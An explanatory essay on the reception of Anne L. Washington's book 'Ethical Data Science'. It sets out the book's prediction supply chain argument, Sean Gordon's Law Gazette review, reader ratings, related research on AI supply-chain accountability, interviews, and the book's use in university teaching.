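# The reception of Anne L. Washington's Ethical Data Science

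## What the book argues and recommends

*Ethical Data Science: Prediction in the Public Interest* is a short academic book about using computers to predict what people will do. Its author, Anne L. Washington, is a computer scientist who also has a degree in library science. She told Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy that she spent many years at the Congressional Research Service, the research office of the US legislature. She was an assistant professor of data policy at New York University when the book came out, and she moved to Duke in 2025.

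*Ethical Data Science* (Washington, 2023) is about predictive algorithms, computer procedures that use past data to estimate how likely a future event or behaviour is. A lender might use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Washington asks whether such work can serve the public. She places the book in public interest technology, a young field named after public interest law that covers technical work done for the public, especially for people with little power.

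Oxford University Press released the electronic edition of Washington's book on 17 November 2023, in its series Oxford Technology Law and Policy. The hardback followed on 23 January 2024. Catalogues list the book's length as between 172 and 184 pages.

### Who pays for a prediction

Washington argues that the organisations funding predictive data science have their own interests, which often conflict with the needs of the people whose data they use. She therefore disputes the view, held by many people, that it is a public good like weather forecasting. Her central claim is that prediction "embeds administrative preferences that often ignore the disenfranchised". An administrative preference here is a choice that suits the running of an organisation, and it need not involve malice or even a mistake.

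An invented example, not one of Washington's, shows how this can happen. A landlord buys a score that gives each applicant's chance of defaulting on the rent. A tenant who defaults costs the landlord $6,000. Turning away a tenant who would have paid costs $500, because the flat stands empty a little longer. If *p* is the chance of default, the landlord saves money by refusing whenever 6,000*p* is greater than 500(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 8%. The landlord therefore refuses an applicant who has a 90% chance of paying.

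If the calculation also includes the applicant's loss, say $3,000 for temporary lodging and a longer search, a wrongful refusal costs $3,500 in total and the cut-off rises to about 37%. The data and the accuracy of the score are the same in both versions, and only the losses counted are different. The landlord, who pays for the score, has no commercial reason to count the applicant's.

The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, announced the book as a guide to producing "better predictive algorithms for the public interest". Greater accuracy is one kind of improvement, and a more accurate score would spare some reliable tenants from rejection. But it would not change the landlord's cut-off, and if Washington is right about funding, accuracy is the smaller part of the problem.

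An obvious objection is that organisations also lose money on bad predictions. A bank that refuses good borrowers forgoes their interest payments, so it has a motive to find its own errors. This objection is strongest when the organisation and the person lose similar amounts from the same error. The landlord also has a motive, but loses $500 where the applicant loses $3,000. Because Washington writes "often", a few systems where the losses are similar would not refute her claim, but evidence that they usually are would count against it.

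The publisher's description of Washington's book calls it proof of the limits of predictive technology "controlled by the few". Sean Gordon, a former data protection officer, noted in his Law Gazette review, *Creating algorithms that serve the public good*, that the book contains real-world case studies. Case studies can show that a kind of failure happens and how it comes about, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

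### The prediction supply chain

Washington's main tool is the prediction supply chain, her name for the sequence of steps and organisations through which data about people becomes a prediction. She treats a prediction like a manufactured product. When a packet of biscuits makes someone ill, an inspector can follow it back through its suppliers to the bad flour. This ability to follow a product back through each step and supplier is called traceability.

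Washington organises the book around data scientists' standard workflow, which runs from gathering data to learning from the results, and adds the legal and commercial interests involved. A list of tasks alone can leave out who did each one, under what contract and who paid for it. Including the organisations shows that somebody could have acted differently at every step. Washington also wants this expanded workflow to expose risky dependencies, where one organisation relies on work that it did not do and perhaps cannot check.

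The central chapters are named after the five stages. The chapter titles below come from the library record for Washington's book, and the concerns come mostly from Gordon's summary in the Law Gazette.

| Stage | Chapter title | Main concern | Way of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Data are people too | Avoiding tainted source data, including data tainted by accident | Painter (inferred) |
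| Model | Dear validity, advice for wayward algorithms | Evidence that a model meets its goals in the real world | Historian |
| Compare | No comparison without representation | Loss of autonomy and dignity when rigid categories sort people by their traits | Librarian (inferred) |
| Optimize | Data science reasoning | Reasoning that the people affected can see and understand | Philosopher (inferred) |
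| Learn | For good | Some benefit to the people who supplied the data | Architect (inferred) |

Gordon gives chapter numbers for only some of these concerns. The last two are matched to chapters here based on the chapter titles and the order in which he discusses the concerns.

The last column pairs each stage with the field in the arts or humanities whose method it borrows. Washington invites data scientists to think like "chefs, painters, historians, librarians, philosophers, and architects". In *Humans have been organizing the world's knowledge for millennia*, an interview with her old department, the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, she confirmed one pairing by comparing model building to the work of historians, who assemble a plausible account from fragmentary sources. The other pairings assume that the list runs in chapter order, starting with chefs for the prologue.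 This fits the confirmed pairing, since historians come third in the list and the model chapter is third counting from the prologue.

The comparison with historians has a practical use. A historian knows that the surviving papers record only part of the past, and that another scholar could build a different account from the same papers. Someone who thinks of a model in this way will ask what is missing from the data and which other models would have fitted as well, which a good score on a test set does not show.

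Washington drew a similar lesson about categories from libraries. She told the Rutgers School of Communication and Information that her training there had shown her how archival collections resemble machine learning benchmarks, the standard data sets on which researchers score their models. In both, somebody selected and labelled the contents. The title of the "compare" chapter, which some booksellers list as "Category hacking", plays on the American colonists' complaint about taxation without representation. The pun fits because people can lack representation both in a data set and among those who draw up its categories.

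The "optimize" chapter has the longest traceable history. It shares its title with a talk about the risks of efficiency and optimization that Washington gave as a 2016–17 fellow at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Optimizing means picking the option that scores best on a chosen measure, as the landlord did at 8%. The landlord calculated correctly, but the problem was the choice of measure, which has to be settled by argument rather than calculation.

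### Following one score down the chain

The landlord's score can also show what the stages are for. At the source of this hypothetical chain, a county court publishes its eviction filings, and a data company copies them, including cases that the tenant went on to win. The court could have attached the outcome to each record, or the company could have waited for the outcomes before selling the records.

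A software firm then builds the model. It wants to predict unpaid rent but has no rent records, so it treats a court filing as a sign of default. The firm could have bought a sample of real payment histories and checked how often the sign was wrong.

To compare applicants, the software sorts them into those with a filing and those without. This puts a woman who won her case against a negligent landlord in the same category as a man who left owing a year's rent. A third category would have separated them if the data company had kept the case outcomes in the first step. The software firm cannot recover the discarded outcomes, which is the kind of dependency Washington has in mind.

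The software firm supplies a default cut-off and most landlords leave it unchanged, so each can say the other decided. A regulator could require one of them to take responsibility for the decision.

The last stage is learning from results, but the results are incomplete. The landlord finds out when an accepted tenant defaults, but nobody finds out when a refused applicant would have paid, because that applicant rents elsewhere or not at all. Since these mistaken refusals are missing from the records, the score can look sound for years. An appeals process would reveal some of them.

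The method turns a vague complaint about an unfair algorithm into several specific ones, each aimed at a particular party in the supply chain. Its weakness is that the necessary records may be unavailable. Many countries legally require food companies to keep batch records, whereas a data company may treat its sources as a trade secret, and a copied file carries no batch number. A rejected tenant who wanted to trace the score would probably get no further than the landlord. The supply chain describes how predictions are made, but using it to hold anyone accountable requires somebody to compel disclosure first.

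### Research ethics and the recommendations

The book therefore recommends disclosure, among other things. The chapter after the five stages is titled "Show us your work or someone gets hurt", and in Gordon's account for the Law Gazette, the reasoning behind an algorithm must be both transparent and intelligible to the people it affects. Intelligibility is much harder to achieve. A firm can be transparent by publishing its code, but a refused tenant may still not know which record led to the refusal.

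Washington also looks to research ethics for ways to intervene. The best-known American statement on the subject, the Belmont Report of 1979, set out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves, which in practice means asking for informed consent. Beneficence requires them to avoid harm and seek benefits that outweigh the risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results.

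Two of the concerns in Gordon's summary correspond closely to the Belmont principles. The worry about autonomy and dignity under rigid categories falls under respect for persons. Washington's complaint about the disenfranchised concerns justice, because some people supply the data and bear the errors while an organisation collects the gains. Her conclusion that people should gain something from supplying their data is close to beneficence but goes further, since under the Belmont principles the benefit may go to society at large.

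Applying rules for medical and behavioural research to commercial data requires an extra premise, that a file about a person deserves some of the protection that the person does. The title "Data are people too" states this premise. A shopper goes through nothing like a research volunteer's needle or interview when a company collects a purchase record, so a sceptic could object that the shopper doesn't need similar protection. That objection is less persuasive once another company uses the record to refuse the shopper a home.

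Gordon describes the practical advice as a way to make each link in the chain as neutral as possible towards any outcome that somebody expects or wants. Neutrality is a sensible aim for a court record, but it fits the later stages less well because neither of the landlord's cut-offs is neutral. The 8% cut-off leaves out the applicant's losses, and the 37% cut-off includes them. The publisher's summary of Washington's book instead describes human values as a counterbalance to institutional incentives, which is not a neutral role. On that reading, the book recommends that more people take part in open argument about whose interests a prediction should serve.

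Washington recommends a more inclusive data science, arguing that prediction has limits when a few organisations control it. She hopes that methods borrowed from the arts and humanities will let people with different expertise, such as programmers and lawyers, discuss a technical project together.

The publisher of Washington's book lists its readers as practitioners, academics, students, policy makers and legislators, and promises that all of them can learn to identify social dynamics in data, reflect on ethical questions and deliberate over solutions. These readers want different things from a book of fewer than 200 pages. A working data scientist needs instructions to use right away, while a legislator needs to know which step of the chain a law could regulate.

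## What reviewers and readers said

The fullest published opinion of *Ethical Data Science* is Sean Gordon's review in the Law Society Gazette, which is read mostly by solicitors in England and Wales. Gordon gave the book three stars out of five. Web searches by title turned up no other published review, either in academic journals or in Choice, an American magazine that helps librarians decide what to buy. Such searches can easily miss a short notice in a subscription journal such as *Information Polity*.

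### The Law Gazette review

Gordon's review is undated, but it had appeared by 27 April 2024, when the book's page at Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, was archived with a quotation from it. The electronic edition came out in November 2023, so Gordon probably published the review in the five months between.

Sean Gordon describes himself as a former compliance officer for legal practice, who makes sure a law firm follows its professional rules, and a former data protection officer, who does a similar job for the law on personal data. He counts himself among the "less specialised readers" of Washington's book, but this is true only of the data science. The Law Society Gazette's page on him lists his reviews of books on data protection law, internet jurisdiction and the legal challenges of big data. He is therefore rather like the policy makers Washington hoped to reach, who know the rules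 about data but have never built a model.

Gordon accepts Washington's starting point about who pays for predictions and presents it in his own voice as a description of the problem. He adds that usually only large companies and public bodies can collect enough data to find reliable patterns, and Washington's introduction makes much the same point about resources. His agreement shows that a lawyer can find the argument convincing, but he offers no evidence of his own.

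He also praises the book's clear language and logic, and thinks specialists in data protection law might find the case studies and references alone worth the price. He calls that price, £25.99, relatively modest, which it is by the standards of legal publishing. Gordon, in *Legal Operations in the Age of AI and Data*, a review of another book, described £149 as expensive.

He complains that the book returns to the supply chain so often that it risks alienating people outside the field. It seems to him to be meant for data scientists, and he advises readers with a more general interest in big data or AI not to read it straight through. Even for data scientists, he says only that the step-by-step approach "may potentially" serve them well.

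The Law Society Gazette's three stars for Washington's book look like a middling mark. It also gave three stars to Chris Reed's book on regulating AI for fairness, reviewed in *AI Fairness and Beyond*, and to a £215 collection of articles, reviewed in *Handbook on Governance and Data Science*. Washington's book was therefore not singled out for a low score, though three reviews are too few to show what rating the magazine normally gives.

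### Gordon's points against Washington's text

Neither Gordon nor Washington makes the comparisons that follow, which set his points beside what she wrote.

He has a good case about repetition. The book goes through the five stages of the prediction supply chain four times before chapter 1. Washington outlines them chapter by chapter in the introduction. In the prologue she lists them again, pairing each with a discipline from the arts or humanities, and then a third time, pairing each with an idea from research ethics: informed consent for source, justice for model, autonomy for compare, trade-offs for optimize and beneficence for learn. A case study then applies all five stages to a failed Australian welfare system.

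The five central chapters then go through the stages again, each covering the technical need for its activity, the history and the related ethical concepts. This suits a data scientist who is cleaning a data set and wants the chapter on sources. The repetition is harder on a lawyer reading the book straight through, even though the design explains it.

Gordon's remedy of skipping about has a drawback, as the Australian case shows. The government launched its Online Compliance Intervention in 2016 to find people it had overpaid, and the press named it Robodebt. By Washington's account, it wrongly accused 700,000 residents of fraud over three years. One cause arose at the source stage. The form did not require applicants to answer the question about income, many left it blank, and the welfare office relied on figures from the tax agency.

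Those figures were annual, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the system often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the system calculated their income as $500 in every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and properly on benefits. It then produced a debt that the person did not owe.

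A blank box on a form need not do much harm if a caseworker later calls to ask about it. But Washington notes that the welfare office was cutting staff just as they had more and more exceptions to handle. The damage came from several choices together, and someone who read only the chapter on sources could miss that. A general reader might do better to start with the prologue, which presents the whole chain of choices in one story, and then read the last two chapters, on correcting predictive systems and on alternatives to them.

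#### Who the book is for

Gordon's impression is that Washington is really writing for data scientists, despite her much longer list of intended readers. Washington's own outline gives this some support, since she describes all five stage chapters as being about what data scientists do, such as how they find sources or decide that two people are similar. The German bookseller Schweitzer lists the readership as higher education, which is narrower than Washington's list but wider than data scientists alone.

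Gordon also weakens his own point in his last paragraph by recommending the book to data protection lawyers. However, he recommends it for the cases and references, which a reader can use without following the argument. His review still counts against the claim to breadth, because he found the structure off-putting even though he understood the prose, agreed with the premise and had professional reasons to be interested. He is one reader, and a student whose teacher chooses the chapters might have no such trouble.

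#### Analogy or description

Gordon refers to the "supply-chain analogy", but Washington writes that the prediction supply chain "is not a metaphor". The distinction affects whether she needs to keep returning to it. She could have drawn an analogy once and moved on, but if the chain literally describes how firms make predictions, it is her subject and she has reason to return to it.

Washington's best evidence is an example from insurance. A shopper searches for gym equipment and buys an exercise bike. The shop adds the purchase to a profile of the customer, and the bank bundles it with other transactions. A data broker buys profiles from the search engine, the shop and the bank, then sells them to an insurance company, which uses them to predict its clients' health. Washington says that buying the bike counted as a sign of risk for somebody with a long commute. The firms in this example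 trade a product and each adds something to it, so the term "supply chain" applies literally.

The literal reading fits Robodebt less well, because two agencies of one government exchanged records and nobody bought anything. Washington allows for exchanges without payment, but "supply chain" then covers almost any transfer of data. Data also differ from goods in that a broker can sell the same profile to a hundred insurers and still have it, which makes a recall much harder. Gordon's reading is somewhat understandable, since the introduction opens by comparing data science to a smoothie and the prologue moves on to hot dogs. A reader could easily take the supply chain for another comparison.

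Whether predictions have suppliers literally or only by analogy matters most for policy. Washington points to guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on buying minerals from conflict zones. A regulator can adapt rules like these if predictions really have suppliers, but would need a separate argument for applying them if the comparison is only an analogy.

#### Neutral links

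Washington is more wary of the word "neutral" than Gordon is in his summary of her advice. She writes that data science for the public good "is not just about seemingly neutral scientific rigor". She also has a preference about outcomes, since she wants it to get better at serving outliers, the vulnerable and the least profitable.

Gordon may mean only that an analyst should not bend the work towards the answer the client hopes for, which would bring the two views closer. Washington's chapter on models, which questions the assumptions behind a predictive goal, would help with that. But Robodebt shows why this narrower aim falls short. Spreading income evenly over the year is neutral in that it applies the same arithmetic to everybody, but it produces false debts for people with irregular work while doing no harm to those with steady salaries.

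#### The proposal for lawmakers

Gordon leaves out Washington's argument about administrative burden, which might have interested his readers most. In chapter 6 she argues that any measure of a system's efficiency should include this burden, which is the time and effort people must spend dealing with an organisation, including correcting its mistakes. She suggests that "a Paperwork Reduction Act for algorithms" might help regulators and campaigners check claims of efficiency. The American Paperwork Reduction Act makes federal agencies estimate how many hours the public will spend on their forms.

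Suppose an agency automates its checks and saves 20,000 hours of staff time a year. The new system wrongly flags 10,000 people, and each spends five hours finding old payslips and waiting on the phone. The public loses 50,000 hours, but only the agency's saving of 20,000 appears in its accounts. Under Washington's proposal, a regulator would see both figures.

The second figure is hard to get. An agency can time a form before sending it out, but the burden of faulty predictions depends on how often the system is wrong, which an agency confident in its system will tend to underestimate. Washington proposes tracking feedback once the system is running. That would miss people who pay a false debt because they cannot face disputing it, so the official count would probably be too low. Even a low count could embarrass an agency whose savings were small.

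### Booksellers and Goodreads

The booksellers Abbey's, Schweitzer and the Canadian chain Indigo quote only the last sentence of Gordon's review, in which he says that the case studies and references may justify the price for data protection lawyers. They omit his three-star rating and his complaint about repetition. The quotation probably came from the publisher's own book data, since the wording is identical in three countries and Schweitzer credits its bibliographic data to the publishers or to the trade supplier Nielsen.

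The shops quote Gordon's sentence in full, including the cautious "may", but leave out what comes before it. In the review, it directly follows the advice that general readers not read the book in order, and it gives one group of lawyers a reason to buy the book anyway. On a sales page, the remark that the cases and references "alone" justify the cost suggests that Gordon thought even more highly of the rest.

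There is less evidence of what ordinary readers thought. On 28 January 2026 the hardback had five ratings on the book review site Goodreads. Four readers gave it four stars and one gave it three, for a mean of 3.8. On 25 January the Kindle edition had one rating, of four stars. The site seems to count the two editions separately. If so, there were six ratings in all, with a mean that still rounds to 3.8.

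Five ratings show that a few people thought well of the book, but very little about readers in general. If 30% of readers would give it one or two stars, five readers picked at random would still all give it three or more about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). These five were not a random sample either, because people tend to choose books they expect to like. Two new one-star ratings would lower the hardback's mean from 3.8 to 3.0.

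The only written entry, from 22 July 2024, consists of three sentences copied from the book without comment, so it is unclear whether the reader agreed with them. They concern "deviant" data science, which Washington defines as work outside the traditional lines of power. She takes up that idea in the concluding chapter, where she imagines prediction without coercive control by large organisations. Gordon does not mention that chapter.

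### Engineers who leave ethics to someone else

A more serious objection comes from research that predates Washington's book and is not about it. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents, to learn what happens to responsibility when engineers assemble a system from parts that other people made. The interviewees often recognised that a system could do harm but thought that preventing it was somebody else's job, usually at another point in the supply chain.

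People's excuses varied with how close they worked to the final use of the technology. One engineer who worked far from any final use compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines, who cannot help it if a customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who had built a machine translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the software framework because others had written it. He considered any bias in the translations the responsibility of the client who would use the service. Nearer the end of the chain, a technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for the defence industry was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

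Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity is good engineering, but people also learn from it where their concern may stop. Ethics checklists fit badly with modular work because they cover matters that an engineer neither sees nor controls. Some teams passed the forms on to contractors.

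With only 27 interviews, some of them arranged through existing contacts, the study cannot show how common these attitudes are, but it does describe a way of thinking that Washington's method has to deal with. Tracing would remove one defence. If a record shows who chose the translation framework and who released the demonstration, nobody can claim that no one made the decision. But most of these engineers had enough information about possible harms. They lacked a reason to regard those harms as their own concern, and a record of the steps does not give them one. Tracing could even make matters worse, because Washington deliberately divides data science into discrete stages to find the faults in each, and an engineer who already thinks in modules may take the division as permission to look after one stage and ignore the rest.

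Washington's examples from manufacturing suggest a reply. Labour violations in sportswear manufacturing came to light after buyers demanded that subcontractors name their suppliers. The buyers could take their business elsewhere, so this worked without any change in the factories' attitudes. Widder and Nafus consider a similar approach as one of three ways forward. Companies that buy AI components could routinely ask whether the people in the data had consented and whether the workers who labelled it had been paid a proper wage. They think that just having to answer would help suppliers acknowledge their part.

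Gansky and McDonald, however, think such questioning is unrealistic in the market for brokered data. Widder and Nafus find it more feasible in computer vision, software that interprets images. This is a problem for Washington's insurance example, which involves a data broker. The insurer has little reason to question profiles it is glad to have, and the shopper, who does have a reason, is not the broker's customer. Tracing answers the objection only where a buyer or a regulator insists on the record and can punish a bad one.

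In the mildest of the three ways forward, engineers keep modularity and each add what they know to a document that travels with the model, which is close to tracing in Washington's sense. In the most radical, developers give up modularity and build software together with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus cite a project with community health workers in North Carolina, in which the researchers met weekly for 19 months and then fortnightly for six to produce a patient intake form. Nobody on such a project can say that the users are someone else's concern, but few companies would pay for two years of meetings.

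Widder later took the argument further in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023), which reviewed 67 sources and argued that "supply chain" is the wrong frame for the ethics of AI. They describe a supply chain as a series of separate tasks that ends when somebody consumes the product. They prefer "value chain", which includes the relationships between the parties, what flows back up the chain, such as money and knowledge, and the energy, water and minerals that computing uses.

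Part of this criticism does not apply to Washington. She already puts commercial interests at the centre of her chain, and she describes the process as an ongoing cycle in which feedback should lead to corrections. The contrast between the two terms is also not as sharp as it first seems, since Attard-Frost and Widder themselves define value chains as "linear networking structures". The two do differ on physical resources. None of Washington's five stages deals with the electricity or minerals behind a prediction, so somebody who wanted to know its environmental impact would need the wider frame.

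Somebody disputing a false welfare debt would get less from the other frame than from Washington's. That person needs to find out who decided to average the income figures and who can cancel the demand. Washington's shorter chain leads to those people more directly, but neither frame requires an official to reply.

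## Interviews, talks, teaching and citations

Anne Washington told the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, where she earned her library degree, that she wanted the book to "forge connections and solidarities between technologists and other disciplines". That is a demanding standard for the book's reception, because it requires a programmer and a lawyer, for example, to think about a prediction together as well as read the book.

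### The Rutgers interview

The school asked Washington seven questions, and only the last was about the book. The interviewer congratulated her and asked to hear more, but raised no criticism for her to answer. The interviewer described the book as due in December 2023, while the introduction calls it recently published. The school probably interviewed her shortly before publication and posted the interview soon after.

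Washington said that prediction often puts financial and political interests ahead of all others. Her criticism therefore applies to governments, such as the one behind Robodebt, as well as companies. She also mentioned that the book pairs technical stages with the arts and humanities, for example by comparing model building to a historian's work.

Her other answers help explain that pairing. She worked in the university library while studying computer science, and has thought ever since about how to manage large digital collections. Her master's thesis was on natural language processing, or how computers handle human language, and her doctoral dissertation was on how people search for information inside organisations. Nick Belkin, a professor at Rutgers, worked with her on the thesis and sat on her dissertation committee.

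Asked what she most wants students to learn, Washington said that information scientists had started the "search revolution" that led to data science. She suggested that computer scientists could pay more attention to the principles of archivists and librarians. She said less about what a librarian or a historian would gain from working with programmers, though the supply chain can help them identify which firm or office to question about a category or a missing record.

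Five web searches found no other interview about the book, but they did not cover Washington's own website, where she would likely list any others.

### Notices and profiles

Four other institutions have mentioned the book on their websites: the Berkman Klein Center, the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies, Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and NYU Steinhardt, the New York University school where Washington taught. All four, like Rutgers, have a connection with her.

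| Institution | Date | What it published about the book | Connection with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Steinhardt | Before publication | A line in her staff profile | Employer at the time |
| Berkman Klein Center | 16 November 2023 | One sentence and a link to the publisher | Faculty fellow, later co-chair of a working group |
| Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies | 1 December 2023 | An entry in its online library | Lists her among its people |
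| Rutgers School of Communication and Information | Around publication | One question and answer | Former student |
| Sanford School of Public Policy | 2025 or later | One sentence in a profile | Current employer |

Universities and research centres write such pages to present their own people well, so none of the five is an independent opinion of the book. The Berkman Klein Center posted its notice the day before the electronic edition came out. The notice is one sentence long, and about half of it is quoted from a description of the book. The pages show that colleagues in law, education and public policy had a chance to hear of the book.

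Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy also describes the book rather mildly, as a study of how society can "harness innovation while protecting fairness and accountability". Few people would disagree with that aim, and the description leaves out Washington's main charge, about who bears the burden of predictions.

In the same profile, Duke asked Washington whether anything in particular had led her to this research. She said she had at first thought the algorithmic accountability movement, which presses organisations to answer for what their automated systems do, was "a distraction". She changed her mind after a conversation at a privacy event, where her peers described smooth experiences with technology that she had not shared. She decided she could help find out when these tools fail, for whom and why.

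Washington told Duke that such failures could stall widespread adoption of the technology, and that as a computer scientist she believes in innovation. Engineers who expect the book to attack prediction may listen to someone who wants prediction to work for more people. Washington also said that technology alone is never the solution, because rules, standards and organisations shape what computers do.

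Duke has also given Washington its Langford Lectureship, which it counts among its highest faculty honours. She was one of four recipients that year, each of whom gives a lunchtime lecture open to Duke's faculty. The university chooses recipients for the interdisciplinary appeal of their research and their commitment to teaching and service, so the award recognises her career, and the book can have been only part of the reason for it. The award suggests that colleagues outside her field find her work interesting, which is some support for her hope of reaching other disciplines.

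### Recorded talks

No recorded talk about the book has come to light. Several recordings cover its themes, but they seem to be older.

The talk closest in subject to the book is a conversation between Washington, the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan and the sociologist Jenna Burrell. Data & Society's *Databites* (2017), a running list of the institute's talks, includes it as number 147, "The Public Interest". NYU Steinhardt's *Government Use of Tech* gives the title as "What is the Public Interest?" and places it first in a series of three on government use of data-driven systems. The speakers asked what it would mean to use such systems in the public interest, a phrase that also appears in the book's subtitle.

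Neither page gives a date for the conversation. It is numbered after a talk on vaccine passports and before three on generative AI and work, which suggests it took place between 2021 and 2023. It is probably background to the book, recorded while Washington was still working out the ideas.

The Centre for Public Impact's podcast *In conversation with computer scientist Anne Washington* is also undated. It introduces her as a member of Data & Society, where she was a fellow in 2016–17, so it may be several years older than the book. The host, Joel Tito, asked what she feared most about governments using AI. She said it can make processes more efficient, but governments should not use it for "really complicated human decisions".

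Robodebt shows why that rule is hard to apply. Comparing a benefit claim with a tax record looks routine, and an official could classify it that way in good faith. Deciding whether somebody owes the government money is much more complicated, and the system did both at once. Washington's later method works better for such a case because following the steps shows where the system went from calculating to accusing someone of owing money.

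### Washington's own courses

Washington told Rutgers that she was teaching a graduate seminar on data science ethics and an undergraduate course called the Power + Politics of Data at New York University. The seminar was for master's students in applied statistics, who were training for technical work. Both courses covered subjects close to the book's.

It is not known whether Washington assigned the book. She mentioned the courses and the book in separate answers and did not connect them. A seminar could cover one stage of the supply chain each week, but only a reading list from after November 2023 would show whether she used the book. Duke's profile of her lists no courses that she teaches there.

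### Other people's courses

A single web search for syllabi found no course elsewhere that assigns the book, but one search is weak evidence because many universities keep reading lists behind a login. The courses it did find still show how a new book gets onto a reading list and how long that can take.

The University of Michigan's *SIADS 503* (2024) is the syllabus of a four-week course on data science ethics that began on 5 March 2024, less than four months after the electronic edition of Washington's book came out in November 2023. The book is in neither the required nor the further readings. However, the teachers last made major changes to the course in summer 2022, and the newest dated readings are from April 2022, so the omission is very weak evidence about the book's reception.

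The course covers many of the same topics. Students spend a week on bias and classification, another on where data come from and a third on accountability. The further readings include a 2018 ProPublica report on health insurers that collect personal details about their customers, a practice similar to Washington's example of the exercise bike. For a quarter of the marks, students assess the likely effects of an invented automated system, which they could do by following her five stages in order.

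A computer science seminar at the University of Washington is a fairer comparison because it took place in early 2025. The students read a different book, *The Ethical Algorithm* by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, at about a chapter a week. Kearns and Roth want designers to write definitions of privacy and fairness into the algorithm itself.

That approach requires less of a computer science class than Washington's. A programmer could adjust the score until the landlord using it refused reliable tenants equally often in two groups, without leaving the classroom or learning who had paid for the score. The landlord could still ignore how a refusal affects the tenant. With Washington's book, the class would study contracts and budgets, which a computer science teacher may feel less able to teach. One seminar is not enough evidence to tell how often teachers choose between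 the two books, or whether this teacher considered Washington's.

The philosopher Zina Ward, in *Data Ethics*, described a required course for master's students in data science at Florida State University. Each student chose one of eight recent trade books, which Ward does not name, and discussed it with a small group over Zoom. She got the idea for the book club "last summer", which was before Washington's book came out if Ward was writing in March 2024.

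Ward built her first reading list partly from other people's syllabi, including one by Solon Barocas, a well-known researcher on fairness in machine learning. The Michigan teachers also thank Barocas for suggestions and acknowledge several earlier syllabi. If teachers commonly work this way, the same readings will pass from course to course, and it may be years before somebody influential adds a new book. Ward calls keeping the list up to date one of the course's biggest challenges.

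She also says she chooses recent texts partly because language models have seen little discussion of them. This makes it somewhat harder for students to have a chatbot write their memos, which must draw on the assigned readings. Washington's book suits this purpose because it has few reviews.

*Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi*, an older collection of course descriptions, covers courses dated from 2017 to 2023, which is too early to show whether teachers use the book. A computer scientist and a philosopher taught a seminar together at Swarthmore College in 2019, and a computer scientist and two political scientists taught a Stanford course in 2023. The connections Washington hoped for therefore existed in some classrooms before she published, so a jointly taught course today would not by itself be evidence of her influence.

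The same caution applies to teaching ethics stage by stage. David Danks's 2023 course at the University of California, San Diego, covered the life cycle of a data science project and taught students that ethical issues arise throughout it. He also discussed the claim that data and technology are neutral. A teacher like Danks could adopt Washington's book without rearranging much of the course. But a later course built around stages might not have been influenced by her at all, unless it also examined the organisations involved and who paid them.

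### Citations and later work

No citation count or citing paper is available, so it is unclear whether researchers have used the prediction supply chain or only listed the book's title. An author can cite a book in a list of works on data ethics after reading only the abstract. A paper that traced a real tenant-screening score back to the court records, and reported where it could no longer be traced, would test whether Washington's method works.

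Counting uses of the phrase "supply chain" is a poor way to measure Washington's influence. Widder and Nafus were already writing about the AI supply chain in 2022, so later papers with similar wording may have taken it from them. The count would also include Washington's own papers, which don't show that anyone else took up the idea.

Washington has kept working on the subject. The Berkman Klein Center lists two pieces from 2024 that she wrote with Joanne Cheung. In the first, published by Data & Society in April, they examine the power imbalances and social hierarchies within the idea of the public interest. In the second, published in the *Journal of Integrated Global STEM* in October, they call on technologists to define the public interest more clearly and to commit more firmly to working openly and including more people.

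That call addresses a difficulty in applying the book. In the landlord's case, counting the applicant's losses raised the cut-off. A housing official might also want to count what the city pays for emergency shelter, which would raise it again. Tracing the supply chain can identify who chose the cut-off, but the official would still need some account of the public interest to decide whose losses to count.
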